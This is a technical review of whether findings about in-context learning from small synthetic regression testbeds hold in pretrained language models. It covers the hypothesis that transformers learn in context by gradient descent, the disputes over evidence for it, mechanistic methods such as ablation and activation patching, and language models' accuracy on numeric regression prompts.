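# Whether findings from synthetic in-context learning experiments hold in pretrained language models

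## In-context learning, synthetic testbeds and what counts as transfer

In-context learning is a language model's use of examples or other information in its prompt to do a task, with no change to its weights. A short prompt is enough to show it:

> maison → house, chat → cat, chien →

A capable model continues with "dog". The prompt does not mention translation, and the worked examples do not change the model's weights. With a different prompt, the same model can label film reviews or add numbers. Researchers call a prompt with a few solved cases and one unsolved case a few-shot prompt.

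The ability drew wide attention with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave it 10 to 100 examples per prompt. They left open in a footnote whether such a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, call these two possibilities skill learning and skill recognition. The French prompt probably involves recognition, since the web is full of French–English word pairs, but it is hard to be sure because nobody can list the tasks in a web-sized corpus.

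That difficulty is why so much of the research uses small models and artificial tasks. In a synthetic testbed, the experimenter designs the training distribution and so knows every task in it, the best possible answer to each query and the strategies that could produce that answer. But a finding about a small model trained on artificial sequences may not hold in a model pretrained on natural text.

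### The parts of a transformer

Both sorts of model are usually transformers. A transformer language model cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions, and a small feed-forward network then works on each position separately. If $h_t$ is the residual stream at position $t$, a layer with $M$ heads computes

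$$h_t \;\leftarrow\; h_t + \sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j\le t} a_m(t,j)\,V_m h_j .$$

Here $a_m(t,j)$ is the weight that head $m$ at position $t$ places on position $j$, and $V_m$ is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies from position $j$. The condition $j\le t$ keeps the model from using later positions. Because the heads' contributions are added together, an experimenter can delete or replace one head's term without changing the others in that layer.

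### Linear regression as a testbed

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras, Liang and Valiant introduced what has become the standard testbed. For each training sequence, they draw a hidden weight vector $w$ from a Gaussian distribution in 20 dimensions, draw inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ from another Gaussian, and compute each output as $y_i = w\cdot x_i$, with no noise. The model receives $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$ and has to predict each output from everything before it. Because $w$ changes with each sequence, the model can do well only by inferring the relation between inputs and outputs from the current sequence.

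Ordinary least squares is the right baseline. With fewer than 20 examples, many weight vectors fit the data, and least squares returns the shortest, which is also the best available guess under this Gaussian set-up. With 20 or more, the data determine $w$ and least squares has zero error. The trained transformer's error stays close to that of least squares. Garg and colleagues report that it is 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1.

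The regression experiments began with the question of how the tasks that GPT-3 and similar models can learn in context relate to their training data. The result was narrower, showing that a transformer can be trained to learn a class of functions in context. Still, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, describes a rich body of theory on this testbed and its extensions to generalised linear models. Mao and colleagues note that most studies in this tradition use transformers with fewer than six layers.

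### Two objectives and two kinds of input

The regression model trains on what one may call the in-context objective. Writing $M_\theta$ for a model with weights $\theta$, training looks for

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{w,\,x_1,\dots,x_n}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(M_\theta(x_1,\,w\cdot x_1,\,\dots,\,x_{i-1},\,w\cdot x_{i-1},\,x_i)-w\cdot x_i\Big)^2\right].$$

Every training sequence is a few-shot prompt, and the tasks at test time come from the same family as the tasks in training. A language model instead goes through next-token pretraining. For a text of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$ from a large corpus, training looks for

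$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(t_1,\dots,t_T)\,\sim\,\text{corpus}}\left[-\sum_{k=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})\right].$$

This formula does not refer to tasks or examples. If in-context learning appears, it is a by-product of predicting text. For this reason, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) object to using one term for both cases in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*

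The inputs differ as much as the objectives do. Take a two-dimensional problem with hidden weights $w=(2,-1)$, two worked examples and one query. The toy model receives five real-valued vectors, with each output padded by a zero so that it has the same length as an input:

$$(1,3),\quad(-1,0),\quad(4,1),\quad(7,0),\quad(3,5)$$

A learned linear map carries each vector into the residual stream, and a linear readout at the last position returns a single real number. The two examples fix $w$, so that number should be 1. A language model receives the problem as text:

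```
1, 3 -> -1
4, 1 -> 7
3, 5 ->
```

In the text version of the regression task, the model has to assemble quantities from tokens, and how a number splits into tokens depends on the tokenizer. The model also has no guarantee that the rule is linear or noiseless, or that there is a rule. It outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and its training objective rewarded only the probability of the correct token, so a close wrong number was penalized as much as a distant one. The toy model's squared error, by contrast, shrinks as the guess gets closer. A language model that fails on the text version may have failed at reading digits or identifying the kind of problem, so its failure alone is weak evidence about whether it can do regression.

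### Five things that may transfer

"Does the finding hold in language models?" is ambiguous, because synthetic experiments yield findings of quite different kinds. Five of them need separate treatment.

| What may transfer | Example of a claim from a testbed | What a test on pretrained models needs |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour | Predictions match least squares | Scores on comparable prompts, with rival strategies that predict different scores |
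| An internal mechanism | A certain type of attention head does the work | Interventions on the model's activations, in addition to a match in outputs |
| A course of training | In-context learning appears abruptly, or fades later | Checkpoints from a pretraining run, all measured in the same way |
| A cause in the data | In-context learning arises only if items recur in clusters | Training runs that differ in that property of the data and in little else |
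| A prediction about architecture | One design learns in context and another does not | Both designs trained on the same text at matched size |

Success in one row does not imply success in any other. A language model might do regression as well as the toy model but use a different method, or it might have the same kind of head but develop it gradually, whereas the toy model developed it suddenly.

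### Measuring the behaviour

Even a match in behaviour depends on the choice of measure, and the literature has used two measures under the same name. One is few-shot accuracy, the share of test queries that a model answers correctly after a handful of worked examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) use prompts with ten example pairs and one query, and average accuracy over 19 natural-language tasks with 100 prompts each.

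The older measure uses a model's loss at different points in a text and involves no tasks. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and it generally falls as the text goes on because the model has more context to predict from. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined the in-context learning score as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily and report that other choices lead to the same conclusions. Yin and Steinhardt reverse the sign, so that a higher value is better, and call it token-loss difference.

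The loss-based measure, which compares loss at the 50th and 500th tokens, could diverge from few-shot performance. By the 500th token of a novel, the earlier text has established the characters' names, the setting and the style, which help a model predict the next word even though there is no task to learn. Ten pairs of French and English words take up only a few dozen tokens, so much of the learning in a few-shot prompt can be over before the 50th token. Olsson and colleagues knew of the distinction, but they preferred the loss-based measure because it did not depend on a choice of tasks, and they expected it to correlate with few-shot performance on average.

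Yin and Steinhardt ablated attention heads in 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by replacing its output with its average. Few-shot accuracy fell most when they ablated a set of heads that carry an encoding of the task. In the models above 345 million parameters, token-loss difference suffered more from the loss of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If the two measures tracked the same ability, they should depend on the same parts of the network. A change in token-loss difference therefore does not confirm a synthetic result about few-shot learning, and a change in few-shot accuracy does not confirm one about token-loss difference.

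### Why matching behaviour leaves the mechanism open

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) takes a distinction from Pylyshyn's work in the philosophy of cognitive science. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent if they also do it by the same algorithm on the same functional architecture. Least-squares regression illustrates the difference, because several algorithms reach the same solution. Gradient descent starts from a guess for $w$ and repeatedly moves it down the slope of the error. Iterative Newton's method improves an estimate $M_k$ of the inverse of the data matrix $S = X^\top X$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs, by the rule $M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k$. It reaches a precise answer in exponentially fewer steps than gradient descent, but the two give the same predictions if run for long enough.

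In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on the regression task of Garg and colleagues and fitted a separate readout to every layer to see how its predictions formed. Each middle layer made roughly as much progress as three iterations of Newton's method, and some single layers made as much as hundreds of steps of gradient descent. This does not settle which algorithm the transformer uses, because in later work that Fu and colleagues cite, a variant of gradient descent matches the speed of Newton's method.

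The same caution applies when experimenters give the synthetic task to a pretrained model. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) examines whether TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, implements gradient descent. It compares the model's squared error on random linear tasks with that of one-step gradient descent and a refined version of it. A clear difference in error would be evidence against those two algorithms, but matching errors would not rule out other algorithms that produce the same error.

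*From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning* (Wibisono and Wang, 2024) gives a more extreme case. It uses a continuous bag-of-words model, a classical language model that predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors of the other words in the sentence. The model has no attention heads and ignores word order, yet it can correctly complete a prompt of country–capital pairs because each capital appears near its country in the training text. Wibisono and Wang add that transformers need not do it this way, but one could not rule that out from the completions alone.

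To study mechanisms, researchers intervene on a model with methods such as activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run into another to see what information it carries. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in", save the activations, and copy one of them into the Colosseum run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried the identity of the landmark.

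*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses exhaustive patching of this sort to show how far equally good models can differ internally. They trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a binary sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They also tested GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture, trained with one recipe but different random seeds, on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Accuracy ranged from 98.9% to 99.8%. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to carry the answer, and the other five models needed two. Under a stricter threshold, the number varied between two and three among the five models, which differed only in seed. For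 two tiny networks built to have identical outputs at a given delay, they prove that no number of input–output trials at that delay can certify the internal property that distinguishes the networks. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

Two heads and three heads may not amount to different mechanisms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the observation that one algorithm can have several implementations and one circuit can fit several descriptions. The number of heads is a fact about the implementation, so the algorithm may be the same even when the number differs. Anyone claiming that a mechanism transfers therefore has to specify whether they mean the implementation or the algorithm. "Heads that copy earlier patterns exist and matter in both models" is a much weaker claim than "both models run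 the same algorithm", and considerably easier to support.

Interventions can also mislead. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component suffices to restore a behaviour, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Some models also contain backup heads, which take over when an experimenter disables the main one and can compensate for about 70% of what is lost, so ablation understates what the main head does. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reviews further evidence that results vary with the replacement value, metric and reference distribution, and that a patch can change behaviour by activating a pathway the model does not normally use.

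### Training, data and architecture

Testing claims about the course of training requires checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved partway through training. A finished model does not show whether an ability arrived suddenly. A single checkpoint can also mislead about mechanism. In one of the language models that He and colleagues followed, the smallest sufficient set of heads grew from two to three and shrank back to two over the second half of training, while accuracy stayed the same.

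In a synthetic testbed, researchers can change the training data and measure the effect, which is rarely possible with pretraining. Wibisono and Wang did this with a bag-of-words model. Its accuracy on an analogy task was zero when every training sentence contained exactly one related word pair, and perfect when half the sentences contained a pair and half contained none. Breaking up half of the pairs brought accuracy back to zero, but accuracy held up when the same was done to a mixture of sentences with two pairs and sentences with none. With Llama 2, a pretrained model from Meta, they could only check whether its behavior was consistent with such a cause. Given six country–capital pairs as examples, Llama 2 named the capital correctly 96% of the time when it was the country's largest city and 58% when it was not. This fits an explanation from co-occurrence, because large cities appear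 more often in text, but it fits equally well with the model having inferred the wrong relation and answering with the largest city.

Architectures are also hard to compare in a controlled way, because any two released models differ in data, size and training recipe as well as design. The regression testbed removes these differences, and Fu and colleagues used it to train LSTMs, an older recurrent design, on the same task as transformers. They found that the LSTMs' predictions, unlike a transformer's, do not improve from layer to layer. Olsson and colleagues ran a similar experiment on language models, altering the transformer so that induction heads formed at a different point in training, and the jump in the models' in-context learning score shifted accordingly. Such experiments quickly become expensive as models grow. Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence that induction heads account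 for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium-strength and only correlational for large models.

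## Whether language models learn in context by gradient descent

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* showed that a toy transformer can match least squares on linear functions, but not how it does so. Late in 2022, three groups proposed within weeks of one another that transformers learn in context by gradient descent. Two studied small models trained on regression. The third made the claim about GPT models pretrained on text, and much of the later dispute is over whether results from regression models support that claim.

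### One attention layer as one gradient step

The simplest version comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Take a linear model $y = Wx$ and its squared loss on $N$ examples,

$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2 .$$

One gradient step of size $\eta$ from initial weights $W_0$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i^\top ,$$

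so the prediction for a query $x$ changes by $\Delta W x$. In that product, each example contributes its error, $W_0x_i-y_i$, weighted by the dot product of its input with the query. An attention head does something similar, since it adds up one "value" vector per token, weighted by the dot product of that token's "key" with the current token's "query". Standard attention then passes the dot products through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. Von Oswald and colleagues leave the softmax out, and the result is called linear attention:

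$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_V e_i)\,\big[(W_K e_i)^\top (W_Q e_j)\big].$$

Each token $e_i=(x_i,y_i)$ holds an input and its output together. The following matrices make the layer perform the gradient step:

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\ W_0&-I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{N}I .$$

The key and query matrices pick out the inputs, the value matrix computes the error on each example, and $P$ sets the step size. The query token starts with $-W_0x$ in the slot for its unknown output, and a final readout flips the sign.

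Suppose the examples are $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, the starting weight is 0, the step size is 0.2 and the query is $x=3$. The errors are $-2$ and $-4$, and multiplying them by their inputs gives $-2$ and $-8$. Dividing the step size by the number of examples gives 0.1, so one step of gradient descent raises the weight by $0.1\times 10=1$, and the prediction is 3. In the attention layer, the keys are 1 and 2, and their products with the query are 3 and 6. The values are $-2$ and $-4$, so the weighted sum is $-30$, and multiplying it by $-0.1$ also gives 3. The least-squares weight is 2, which gives a prediction of 6. Swapping the two examples changes neither calculation's result, because both sum over the examples.

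A second layer takes a second step. The first layer has also subtracted the improved model's prediction from each example's output, so the example tokens have become $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$. The second layer fits the remaining outputs and moves the answer to 4.5, and a third would move it to 5.25. The layers change the data rather than the weight, so the improved weight never appears anywhere in the network. This matters for anyone looking for this mechanism in a language model.

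### What trained toy models do

A construction proves only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on random regression tasks with ten input variables and ten examples each, then compared it with one step of gradient descent at the best step size. On 10,000 new tasks, the two made almost exactly the same predictions, even when inputs were scaled beyond the training range. After a correction for scale, the trained matrices matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. Comparing the weights directly gives much better evidence than matching outputs.

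Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that, for one layer of linear attention and Gaussian inputs, the weights with the lowest possible loss perform one step of preconditioned gradient descent. This method multiplies the gradient by a matrix to correct for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, it reduces to an ordinary step of size $n/(n+d+1)$ for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, or about 0.48 for ten examples in ten dimensions. For $L$ layers, they proved only that the weights at certain critical points, where the slope of the training loss is zero, perform $L$ such steps. They did not prove that training reaches one of these points.

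Toy models match gradient descent less closely as they become more like real transformers. With two or more layers, the models von Oswald and colleagues trained outperform plain gradient descent. To describe them, the group needed a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at every step, and for five layers they had to tune a step size and a transformation strength for each layer. A single softmax layer could not match one gradient step, though a second head can largely cancel the error from the softmax. When inputs and outputs were in separate tokens, as they are in text, a two-layer model performed one step rather than two, apparently because it used the first layer to merge each output with its input.

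Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, also began with constructions, one for a gradient step on a single example and one for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. They then trained a 16-layer softmax transformer on noiseless eight-dimensional problems. Its predictions matched ordinary least squares closely, and matched one gradient step or a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example, much less well. The best-fitting algorithm also changed with the model's depth and the noise in the data. So even on synthetic problems, "transformers learn by gradient descent" describes shallow linear-attention models well but is more doubtful for deep softmax models.

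### The claim about GPT models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the claim for pretrained language models. They also drop the softmax, and then split the attention sum into a part from the demonstrations (the worked examples in the prompt) and a part from the other tokens. For an attention query $q$ and demonstration tokens $x'_i$, the output of a head becomes

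$$\Big(W_{\text{ZSL}}+\sum_i (W_Vx'_i)(W_Kx'_i)^\top\Big)\,q ,$$

where $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ is what the head would apply with no demonstrations. A linear layer trained by gradient descent has the same form, an initial matrix plus a sum of products of two vectors. Dai and colleagues therefore call the vectors $W_Vx'_i$ "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, that is, as further training of the model on the demonstrations.

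Attention in a GPT model resembles gradient descent less than it appears to. In the regression construction, the value vector is the model's error on an example, so adding up the values lowers a loss. In a GPT model, the value vector is $W_V$ applied to a token's representation, and the algebra gives no reason to think that the sum lowers any loss.

The case therefore rests on the experiments. Dai and colleagues took GPT models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters and six text-classification datasets, and gave each model up to 32 demonstrations. For comparison they fine-tuned the key and value matrices with one pass through the same demonstrations in the same order. They report that:

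- in-context learning also got right 86% (smaller model) and 89% (larger model) of the queries that fine-tuning had corrected;
- the two methods shifted the attention layers' outputs in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.23, against roughly zero for a random shift;
- the attention weights under in-context learning resembled those of the fine-tuned model (0.44 in the smaller model) more than those of the original (0.34).

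The 86% is less impressive next to the accuracies in the same paper. On SST-2, a sentiment dataset, the smaller model with demonstrations was right on 92.7% of all queries and on 91.8% of those that fine-tuning had corrected. On Subj, the figures are 90.0% and 87.2%. An equally accurate classifier unrelated to fine-tuning would have scored about the same on the corrected queries. On other datasets, the model was more accurate on the corrected queries than overall. The largest difference was on CB (87.5% compared with 57.1%), which has only 56 validation examples. Fine-tuning also improved SST-2 accuracy much less than the demonstrations did, raising it from 70.5% to 73.9%, while the demonstrations raised it to 92.7%.

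### Similarity scores in untrained models

In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) challenged the other two measures. Dai and colleagues had normalised each output vector to unit length before subtracting the output without demonstrations. After normalisation, the subtraction no longer cancels that shared vector, which makes unrelated changes look alike. Deutch and colleagues showed that two independent random changes, each with a squared length three times that of the original output, would get a similarity of 0.25, higher than either average in the original paper. Removing the normalisation lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 0.187 to 0.102. They also changed the attention-weight measure to compare changes in the weights, because the raw weights are already similar.

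They then ran the corrected measures on a model with random weights, which cannot learn in context.

| Dataset | Outputs, pretrained | Outputs, untrained | Attention weights, pretrained | Attention weights, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST-5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

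On the attention-output measure, the untrained model does as well as the pretrained one on four of the five datasets, so the measure is not detecting a learning algorithm acquired in pretraining. The attention-weight results are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. The pretrained model does clearly better on SST-5 and leads by a smaller margin on Subj.

Deutch and colleagues also raise an objection that does not depend on any similarity measure. During a forward pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, but in ordinary fine-tuning, the change to a layer's weights depends on a gradient that passes back through all the later layers. A forward pass therefore cannot easily copy ordinary fine-tuning layer by layer. To see how much this matters, they built a version of gradient descent that avoids the problem by having each layer predict the next token and learn only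 from the error in that prediction. Average similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention weights. These scores are still low, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that the increase came from the new procedure's larger updates.

The two literatures use "gradient descent" to mean different things. In the regression work, a transformer runs gradient descent on a small linear model implicit in its activations. In Dai and colleagues' account, gradient descent trains the transformer itself. Evidence for the regression version does not support this account, because the gradient of a GPT model is vastly more complicated than that of a linear model, which is one short sum.

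### Do pretrained weights look like the construction?

Shen and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses. The strong one is that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent for *any* weights produced by pretraining and *any* well-defined task. The weak one is that, for a given task, *some* weights exist that make the two equivalent. The constructions prove the weak hypothesis for linear regression, and experiments with toy models show that training on the in-context objective can produce such weights. Neither result is evidence about the weights that next-token pretraining produces.

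So Shen and colleagues looked at pretrained weights. If LLaMA-7B, which has 4,096-dimensional token vectors, followed the construction literally, its key and query matrices would have 8,192 rows and columns but only 4,096 non-zero entries, making them more than 99.99% zeros. The value matrix would be about 75% zeros. They counted the entries below a small threshold and found far fewer than the construction would require. They also point out that $P$ contains the number of examples, and that it is unclear how a pretrained model would obtain that number.

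This rules out the literal matrices but little else. Von Oswald and colleagues had noted that their construction is not unique, because only the products of the matrices matter. Rotating the keys and queries together leaves every attention score unchanged but fills in many of the zeros. If the residual stream stores inputs and outputs along directions other than the coordinate axes, the remaining zeros disappear too. Testing for these equivalent versions would require examining the products in the right coordinates instead of counting small entries.

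The other observation about weights is that in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the attention weights kept changing between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps while accuracy with eight demonstrations stayed nearly constant. Shen and colleagues infer that many weight settings can produce in-context learning, so a proof for a single setting is not enough. The inference is reasonable, but it does not count against gradient descent in particular. All these checkpoints come from late in training, and an average over all attention weights would change even if the few that mattered for in-context learning did not.

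### The argument from order

Their best-known argument avoids the weights altogether. Let $M_{\Theta_0}$ be the pretrained model, and let an algorithm turn $\Theta_0$ into $\Theta_A$ when it receives the demonstrations in order $A$, and into $\Theta_B$ when it receives them in order $B$. If the algorithm is equivalent to in-context learning, then prompting with either order gives the same output as the corresponding trained model gives with no demonstrations. Subtracting one case from the other,

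$$M_{\Theta_0}(A, x)-M_{\Theta_0}(B, x)=M_{\Theta_A}(x)-M_{\Theta_B}(x).$$

Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all examples before it takes a step, so the order of the examples does not affect the result. Language models' answers are known to depend on that order, so their in-context learning is not full-batch gradient descent.

The proof is sound, and the conclusion is narrower than it may seem. Online gradient descent updates after each example and so depends on order, and so does the attention construction itself once it has more than one layer and a causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones. The examples used earlier hide this, because they lie exactly on one line through the origin. Changing the second example to $(2,5)$, and keeping the starting weight, the step size and the query $x=3$, brings it out:

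| Procedure | $(1,2)$ first | $(2,5)$ first |
|---|---|---|
| One full-batch step | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| One online pass | 6.24 | 6.00 |
| Two attention layers, no mask | 5.40 | 5.40 |
| Two attention layers, causal mask | 5.70 | 5.64 |

The two layers perform two exact gradient steps when there is no causal mask. The mask, which every GPT-style model has, prevents the first example token from attending to the second when it updates its output, so the result is a slightly distorted version of gradient descent that depends on the order of the examples. A language model that ran gradient descent as closely as the mask allows should therefore show some order-sensitivity, and the useful question is how much it should show.

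Shen and colleagues measured how much the order of examples affects in-context learning and fine-tuning. They gave LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations from AG News, a dataset of news articles labeled by topic, in ten random orders, and recorded how much the probabilities of the vocabulary tokens varied. They then fine-tuned the model on the same eight examples in different orders, using gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent and Adam (a common variant with adaptive step sizes). In-context learning was considerably more sensitive to order than any of the three, and they found the same for GPT-J and Qwen-7B.

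The weakness is in the training schedule. Fine-tuning ran for up to 200 passes through eight examples, and it became less sensitive to their order as it went on, presumably because the model had fitted all eight by then. The fine-tuning that Dai and colleagues proposed as the counterpart of in-context learning makes a single pass, in the order of the prompt. Deutch and colleagues make this point in reply and note that sequential updates easily reduce the mismatch. A fair test of the online version would compare order effects after one pass.

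### Fine-tuning LLaMA on the same demonstrations

Shen and colleagues also compared the outputs of in-context learning and fine-tuning. They prompted LLaMA-7B with one, two, four or eight demonstrations from four classification datasets and fine-tuned it on the same demonstrations. They then compared accuracy, the overlap between the ten most probable next tokens, and how closely the probabilities of the overlapping tokens agreed. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, as a stand-in for the small implicit model in the regression papers.

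Prompting and fine-tuning differed on all three measures. As a baseline, Shen and colleagues used the overlap between two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders, which is a better baseline than random noise. This overlap was consistently higher than the overlap between prompting and fine-tuning. The gap did not change much between models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. With a single demonstration, some version of fine-tuning nearly matched the accuracy of prompting on every dataset, but the version was different for each dataset.

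Fine-tuning did badly in this comparison, though. With eight demonstrations, it reached an accuracy of 0.42 on AG News and 0.49 on SST-2, which has only two labels. With 512, it reached 0.69 and 0.75. Shen and colleagues attribute the poor results to overfitting, which is plausible after so many passes through so few examples. The experiment shows convincingly that a prompt does not act like prolonged fine-tuning on a handful of examples, but the regression papers never claimed that it did. They concern one or a few steps of gradient descent on a linear model represented in the activations, and fine-tuning the value matrix of one layer does not reproduce that either. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all possible sub-models, and that the strong hypothesis, as they state it, may be too strict.

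The claim about GPT models is therefore poorly supported. Its main similarity measure does not distinguish a pretrained network from a random one, and fine-tuning a model on its demonstrations gives different answers from prompting it with them. Some heads in a pretrained model may still do something like a few steps of regression on internal representations. Testing this would require finding heads whose value vectors carry errors on the demonstrations, then altering those vectors to see whether the answers change as gradient descent predicts. None of these studies does this. Prompts made of numbers would allow an easier test, since gradient descent and the alternative explanations often predict different numbers.

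### Context as an implicit weight update

Later work keeps the idea that a prompt acts like a change of weights, but asks less of it. Let $W$ be the first weight matrix of a layer's feed-forward network, $A(x)$ the attention output it receives for a query on its own, and $A(C,x)$ the one it receives when a context $C$ precedes the query. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that one can delete the context and get the same result by adding to $W$ the matrix

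$$\Delta W=\frac{W\big(A(C,x)-A(x)\big)A(x)^\top}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $A(x)$ gives $W(A(C,x)-A(x))$, so $(W+\Delta W)A(x)=W A(C,x)$. For example, let $W=(1,1)$, $A(x)=(1,0)$ and $A(C,x)=(1,2)$. With the context, the network receives $W A(C,x)=1+2=3$. The formula gives $\Delta W=(2,0)$, and the new weights $(3,1)$ applied to $(1,0)$ also give 3. The update has rank one, meaning it is the product of a column and a row, and it is the smallest change to $W$ that satisfies the equality.

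*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to every token position and layer, and to the arrangement of skip connections and normalisation found in more realistic transformers. Unlike the regression construction, the formula therefore covers language models as they are actually built. The extension requires an additional update to some bias terms.

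It does so because it is an identity. As Dherin and colleagues say, it holds for any prompt, including one with no examples, and for any weights, including those of an untrained network. It also gives a different update for each query. In the example above, the new weights still return 1 for a second query with $A(x')=(0,1)$, regardless of how the context would have changed the output. Fine-tuning, by contrast, produces one set of weights for all queries, which is a large part of why it counts as learning.

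Dherin and colleagues also describe the updates as gradient descent, with one step for each token of context. They acknowledge that this adds little. Any sequence $W_{i+1}=W_i+G_i$ counts as gradient descent with step size $h$ on the made-up loss $L_i(W)=-\operatorname{trace}(G_i^\top W)/h$, because the gradient of that loss is $-G_i/h$. Even a sequence that moved steadily away from the right answer would count. To recover a step on the actual squared error, they have to assume linear attention and choose the weights by hand, much as von Oswald and colleagues did. Their experimental comparison with fine-tuning uses the linear-function task.

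The claim that one update works for many queries of the same task would not be true by definition. Dherin and colleagues take a first step toward testing it by approximating the query-by-query updates with a single fixed patch to the weights, as a way of compressing prompts. If such a patch, computed from a few demonstrations, worked for new queries in a pretrained model but failed in an untrained one, the claim that the model learns implicitly would have some content. That result still wouldn't show whether gradient descent played any part in producing the patch.

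## Language models doing numeric regression from examples in the prompt

Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, gave language models regression problems written out as text. Their prompts began with an instruction to return only a best estimate of the output, and the examples followed in this format (the numbers here are made up):

```
Feature 0: -1.50
Output: -60.12

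Feature 0: 0.50
Output: 20.16

Feature 0: 1.20
Output:
```

With only these two examples, the candidate strategies give very different answers:

| Strategy | Answer for 1.20 |
|---|---|
| Least squares through the origin | 48.12 |
| Straight line through both points | 48.26 |
| One gradient step from zero, at the best average step size (0.5) | 30.08 |
| Copy the output of the nearest input | 20.16 |
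| Average the outputs | −19.98 |

The hidden rule multiplies the feature by 40. The two examples imply slightly different constants, 40.08 and 40.32, because Vacareanu and colleagues rounded all their numbers to two decimals. In the real experiments, the prompts held 50 examples, and most of these differences shrink.

### Linear functions

Vacareanu and colleagues tested 12 language models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. They gave each model 50 examples and one query, and repeated this with 100 random seeds per dataset. They also fitted standard statistical methods to the same 50 examples, using the default settings in the software library scikit-learn. The methods included linear regression, nearest neighbours, small neural networks, and two methods that combine many decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting.

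In one dataset, the inputs had three features, of which only one affected the output. The mean absolute errors were:

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

The data contain no noise, so linear regression should make no error. Its error of 0.12 is about what rounding would cause. Rounding to two decimals moves the query by 0.0025 on average, and the hidden weight lies between 0 and 100, so the average effect on the output is about $50\times 0.0025=0.125$. Claude 3 Opus was therefore close to the best possible score. GPT-4's error was larger, but still modest compared with outputs that average about 40 in size.

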